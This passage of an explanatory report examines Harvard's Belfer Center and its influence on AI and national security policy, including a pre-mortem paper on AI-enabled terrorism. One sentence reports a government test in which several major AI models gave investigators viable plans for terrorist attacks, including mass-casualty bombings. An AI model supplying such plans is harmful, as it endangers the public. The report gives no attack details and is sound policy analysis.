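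AI companies have far more conversations than this, but they decide what to publish about them. The Observatory's researchers applied Anthropic's usage-reporting method to their own data and found that it would have filtered out 48% of the conversations. They concluded that company reports are skewed toward work-related use. For example, if 30 of 100 conversations were about programming and a filter removed 48 of the others, programming's share would rise from 30% to 58%.

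Anthropic may have had a good reason for the filter. Its Economic Index sorts conversations by the tasks that make up people's jobs, and a chat about a divorce doesn't belong in a study of jobs. Such a study therefore doesn't show everything people do with AI.

The Observatory's own sample has a different bias. Its 85,633 turns come from people who agreed to share their conversations, and who may avoid embarrassing subjects or be unusually interested in AI. Several turns can also come from one conversation, so the sample contains fewer than 85,633 independent observations. For both reasons, its percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample of that size, which would have a margin of error of about a third of a point. The sample can show that certain uses exist and how the counting method changes the results, but not what share of all AI use is personal. Even the 48% might be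 different for Anthropic's own customers.

### The pre-mortem on terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a failure has happened and work out which choices led to it. Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others applied the method to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026. Casper told Pazzanese that recent events had not prompted the project. He hoped it would help prevent an attack or, failing that, speed up an informed discussion afterward so that there would not be a second or third.

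The paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper said the thresholds came from laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California's 2025 law SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. This makes the paper useful to regulators, but the figures don't specify how much an AI system must have contributed for an attack to count as "AI-enabled".

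The paper examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. A developer decides how thoroughly to test and safeguard a model and whether to publish its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A distributor, such as a website that hosts models, decides which ones to offer. Governments decide what to require of both. Publishing the weights is the hardest of these choices to reverse, because a developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own service but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

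The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine testable predictions. Casper described two forecasts to Pazzanese. He expects the first major attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, the dangers that AI companies and government institutes mainly test for. It would count against this forecast if attackers first passed the threshold with a bombing or mass shooting planned with substantial help from AI.

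He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed-weight frontier model with poor safeguards. A closed-weight model is available only through its developer's service. The forecast would be wrong if they used a well-protected closed model, or one that its developer had never released. Because it is easy to call safeguards poor after they fail, a fair test would require someone to grade each company's safeguards before an attack.

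Even then, investigators might struggle to identify the model. A company that runs a closed model may have records of what a terrorist asked it, but no company has such records when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators are therefore most likely to miss a model's role in an attack when the model is open-weight, which could make correct forecasts look wrong.

The history of terrorism gives some reason to doubt the focus on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, and gunmen and bombers killed 130 in Paris in 2015. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, killed about a dozen people in its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, although it injured many more. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks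 as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire experts in terrorism to help. Casper and his co-authors could reply that unconventional attacks have been rare because they are difficult, and that AI might make them easier. That possibility is a good reason to study unconventional attacks, but it doesn't justify neglecting conventional ones.

Other researchers doubt that AI will cause a sudden change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from July 2026, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Two months earlier, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argued that many of the predicted threats were still hypothetical. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and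 easy to adapt, as dynamite was in the 19th century.

By 2026, though, AI models were themselves cheap and easy to use. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026) drew on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years before. Juelich found that the group used it in combat and daily operations as well as for propaganda. She also cites a November test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings.

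Juelich's interviews are good evidence that terrorists have adopted AI, which weakens the claim that the threat is mostly hypothetical. They give less support to the prediction of a sudden catastrophe, since CSIS would expect groups to work AI gradually into their ordinary operations. Both views can be right, because AI could make most terrorist groups only a little more effective each year and still enable one of them to carry out an attack it could not have managed before.

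## Has the center's work changed policy?

Influence on policy is hard to prove because officials hear similar ideas from many people and rarely record where they got them. Good evidence would be testimony to Congress, an official's own account of what changed a decision, or a policy that follows a recommendation and has no more likely source. A citation in an official document also helps, but it is weak evidence on its own because an official can quote a study and ignore its advice.

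Nine months after the 2017 report appeared, the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, published a study with the same title, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Ten of its 218 footnotes cite the report by Allen and Chan. Daniel Hoadley, the Air Force fellow who wrote the study, used the report for examples and analysis, such as the point that software trained to find cats in YouTube videos can also learn to find terrorists in drone footage. He also cited it on Google's withdrawal from military contracts and on the unpredictable ways in which AI fails. He did not cite any of its recommendations. Hoadley and Sayler (2020) kept the cat example when they updated the study.

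Allen and Chan therefore helped explain AI to Congress. Whether anyone took their advice is a separate question.

### What became of the recommendations

Seven of the 11 recommendations in the center's 2017 report resemble something that happened later. In each case, either another source is more likely than the report, or the only link is a person involved in both.

| Recommendation | Later action | Evidence of a link |
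|---|---|---|
| Hold AI war games | A member of the National Security Commission on AI called for them | Personal: the member was Jason Matheny, the report's client |
| Pay for long-term strategic analysis | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 | Personal: Matheny founded it, with private money |
| Invest in counter-AI | DARPA started programs on attacks against machine learning in 2019 and 2025 | Weak: IARPA was already paying for similar work |
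| Spend more on basic research | Pentagon spending on AI rose steeply | Weak: a White House plan of 2016 is a likelier source |
| Study which uses to restrict by treaty | Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 | Weak: the United States had adopted the policy by 2022 |
| Set up AI safety organizations | The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department each opened an AI center in 2023 | Weak: both followed the release of ChatGPT |
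| Counter forgery | DARPA developed detection tools, and the government's standards agency issued guidance in 2024 | Weak: DARPA's work began before the report, and a 2023 executive order required the guidance |

Allen and Chan wanted the Pentagon to fund analysis of AI like the work the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had done on nuclear strategy. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes close to being a RAND for AI. It opened with a $55 million grant, and Georgetown University called it the largest American center on AI policy. But the money came from a private foundation, not the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, cites a different study, Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, which warns that having the best technology does not make a country safe. Matheny may well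 have had the 2017 report in mind too. He also spoke of the need for AI war games in an interview CSET published while he was serving on the commission.

The report's 11 recommendations did not include either of two other bodies that the government created soon after its publication. The Pentagon set up the Joint AI Center in June 2018 to coordinate its AI projects, and Congress created the National Security Commission on AI that August to advise on competitiveness. Hoadley noted that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt, had proposed a Pentagon AI center in 2016, before Allen and Chan published their report. The commission finished its work in 2021, and the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022.

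Matheny, an official involved in research funding, credited a different document with guiding that spending. He spoke at Harvard the winter after the 2017 report came out, in a public conversation recorded in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. When an audience member asked whether the Obama administration's AI plans still mattered, he replied that the 2016 national research plan, which he had helped write, still guided the agencies' investments. He did not mention the 2017 report during the event. According to Hoadley and Sayler, the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI went from just over $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, although the later figure includes autonomous systems.

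Matheny also described IARPA's existing research on protecting machine learning from deliberate deception and corrupted data. The problem was already well known, and he called fooling an image classifier "a kind of favorite parlor trick among computer science undergrads". DARPA would probably have started its own programs regardless of what Allen and Chan wrote. In 2025 it began another, SABER, to test how well battlefield AI withstands attack.

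The safety organizations took much longer to set up. Hoadley wrote in 2018 that the lack of an independent body to set and enforce AI safety standards was perhaps analysts' most immediate concern, citing an official at the government's standards agency. There was still no such body in 2020. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, is the nearest match to the recommendation because the agency belongs to both the military and the intelligence community, but the center works mainly on protecting AI from attackers. The civilian AI Safety Institute opened a few months later to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the testing continues under that name.

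The Biden-Xi statement is the most important of these policies, and the 2017 report has one of its weakest claims to have influenced it. The Pentagon had already promised, in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. Allison and Kissinger's essay urging the American and Chinese leaders to discuss limits on AI came out a year later. It may have encouraged the talks, but the American position was settled by then. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and that is still American policy.

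One of the center's policy proposals did reach Congress. In 2018 Ashton Carter, then the center's director, suggested an "AI czar" to coordinate safety standards and research across the government. Hoadley and Sayler passed the idea on to Congress two years later, and in January 2021 a new law set up a White House office to coordinate AI research. Many others, including the commission, had also asked for better coordination. Hoadley and Sayler introduced Carter as a former secretary of defense and did not mention Harvard, which suggests that much of the idea's weight came from his old job.

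### Who went where, and when

The center cannot take credit for policies that officials made before they joined it. That excludes most of Jake Sullivan's record, since he joined after serving as national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. In that job, he oversaw the limits on selling advanced chips to China and the diplomacy behind the Biden-Xi statement. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China in those years, returned to the center's faculty in 2025.

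Carter's case is harder to judge because he directed the center twice, but he seems to have done more for military AI at the Pentagon than at Harvard. Between his two terms as director, he signed the directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016. Brendan McCord, who later helped build the Joint AI Center, said on the podcast Eye on AI that he began working on defense AI after hearing Carter speak as secretary of defense.

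Others took government posts after their time at the center. Greg Allen co-wrote the 2017 report as a student, and by April 2020 he had written a guide to AI for nontechnical officers, published by the Joint AI Center. The guide is an example of direct influence by Allen rather than by the report. He had moved to CSIS by 2022 and was running its AI center in 2024 (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, CSIS, 2024). In March 2026 he was still hosting CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*.

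Michael Sulmeyer planned cyber policy at the Pentagon before directing the center's cyber project, and in 2024 he became the first assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Ben Buchanan, a fellow in the same project, later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. Between their time at Harvard and these appointments, both were on the founding team of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Buchanan had also published a book on cybersecurity before he joined the White House, so nobody can say how much of his advice there came from his time at Harvard.

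Matheny never worked for the center. He ran IARPA from 2015 to 2018, according to Statecraft, and then founded the Georgetown center. The National Security Commission on AI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists him as a commissioner. He led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before taking over RAND, according to the United States Studies Centre. These posts made him ideally placed to bring the report's ideas into policy, but he was the report's client and was already interested in the subject. His later work may resemble the recommendations only because the students listened to him.

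### What the center says about itself

The Belfer Center says in its review of 2025 that staff at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and State use two of Graham Allison's teaching cases. One is about how to meet the challenge from China, and the other is about how to respond if China quarantined Taiwan. An official could confirm this claim, but it comes from the center itself. Even if it is right, training with the cases may sharpen officials' thinking without changing a decision, and neither case is mainly about AI.

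The center also says that its faculty and fellows advised senior officials "across administrations and allied governments". Much of this happens off the record so that officials can speak frankly, which means outsiders cannot check what the advice was or whether anyone followed it. The center's claim that a research report for the British Parliament cited its Russia Matters project is easier to check, because the report is public. But this is also a citation, and it concerns a subject other than AI.

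Matheny told his Harvard audience that work like theirs made people in government "smarter and wiser", especially when it criticized their choices. This is some support from outside the center, but a guest could be expected to praise his hosts, and he joked that he wanted to be invited back. He was more specific about training. He said government had far fewer people than it needed who understood both machine learning and policy, and he wanted think tanks like the center to produce them. He had brought a Kennedy School graduate who was by then a senior official at IARPA. The center may have had its greatest effect through training, though this effect rarely shows up in citations.

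### Too close to government?

Stephen Walt, who chairs the faculty of the center's International Security Program, is a well-known critic of the foreign policy establishment. In *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018), he argued that experts who move among government, think tanks and universities learn to share the same assumptions because their careers and funding depend on it.

The center's AI work gives this criticism some support. Joseph Nye, who had advised Allen and Chan, wrote the introduction to a 2018 Aspen Institute volume on technology and national security together with Burns and Condoleezza Rice. The volume also includes a lecture by Carter and a chapter by Matheny. A year later, Carter wrote the foreword to *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez 2019), which proposed a national security strategy for AI on behalf of the Atlantic Council, another think tank. When a few people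 who know each other appear in so many places, a reader can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Their agreement can also let mistakes go uncorrected. At the Harvard event, Matheny praised the Pentagon for policies that "prevent the automation within that targeting decision" and gave much of the credit to his host, Eric Rosenbach, who had worked on them. Rosenbach said the decision was easy because he could barely get Siri to find him a hamburger. But the directive does not ban automated targeting decisions. Allen and Chan had made much the same mistake. If a critic of autonomous weapons had been on stage, they might have corrected it.

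Defenders of the center reply that people with experience in government make research usable. In a good example from the same event, IARPA found that intelligence analysts would not trust a machine's forecast unless they could see the evidence behind it, so it accepted systems that performed perhaps 10% worse but could show that evidence. Rosenbach added that an analyst who told Carter of a Russian mobilization based only on a machine's forecast would have had a very uncomfortable meeting. A researcher who had never briefed a secretary of defense might have kept trying to improve accuracy instead.

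This is a good reason to hire former officials, but not to have them interview each other. The center could keep its practitioners and add more people who have no former colleagues to defend. Walt's presence shows that it tolerates dissent on grand strategy. On AI, Stephen Casper's group, which tests companies' claims against its own data, is a step toward this kind of independence.

Donors can narrow the range of views by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for the Georgetown center if Matheny left. He left for the White House in early 2021, but the foundation gave the center another $38.9 million that August. The Charles Koch Foundation, which opposes many American military interventions, paid for the program the Belfer Center shares with MIT. Its gift probably widened the debate, although it also served the foundation's own views.

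### The break with the Pentagon

The Trump administration has distanced the government from Harvard, although some critics think the center is too close to the government. In April 2025, the administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding after the university rejected its demands for changes to hiring, admissions and discipline. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. The center, which has private donors, kept growing during the dispute. It says it held a record number of high-level meetings in 2025 and doubled its financial support for one group of students.

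In a step that directly affected the center, the Defense Department announced on February 6, 2026, that it would end graduate military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard from the 2026–27 academic year, though officers already there could finish, according to WBUR (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary and a Kennedy School graduate, accused the university of tolerating antisemitism and having ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *Pentagon says it's cutting ties with 'woke' Harvard, ending military training* (2026) quotes him as saying that Harvard "no longer meets the needs of the War Department or the military ...".

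The center runs the National Security Fellowship, which brings senior officers and intelligence professionals to Harvard. Twelve officers held it in 2025–26, according to Colleges4us (2026), citing the New York Times. If the Pentagon carried out its order as written, the center lost about a dozen officers a year who would have taken what they learned back to commands and staff jobs. The Kennedy School as a whole stood to lose more. About 8% of its students have a military affiliation, according to *Harvard Kennedy School Prepares Contingency Plans After Pentagon Restricts Military Participation* (2026), and more than 500 service members and veterans enrolled in its degree programs over ten years.

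The School let admitted officers defer for up to four years instead of the usual one, and four other policy schools agreed to consider them quickly. Scholarships could not solve the problem, because active-duty officers need permission to attend no matter who pays. On February 27, Hegseth extended the ban to roughly 22 universities and canceled about 93 fellowships, according to The Standing's *Hegseth cancels 93 military fellowships at elite universities, bars officers from attending* (2026). The extended ban included Tufts, whose Fletcher School was one of the four that had agreed to consider the officers.

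The list also included MIT and Georgetown, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Carnegie Mellon. Officers who wanted to study AI policy lost several of the best places to do it. Hegseth's suggested replacements included Liberty University, Pepperdine and George Mason. A writer in Just Security objected that officers gain from "friction with civilian institutions" and need to understand politics as well as tactics. Civilian researchers also lose something, since those who write about military AI can learn a good deal from officers at the same school who may have to use it.

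The order did not mention the Pentagon's research grants to Harvard, and a spokesperson declined to tell Higher Ed Dive whether they were at risk.
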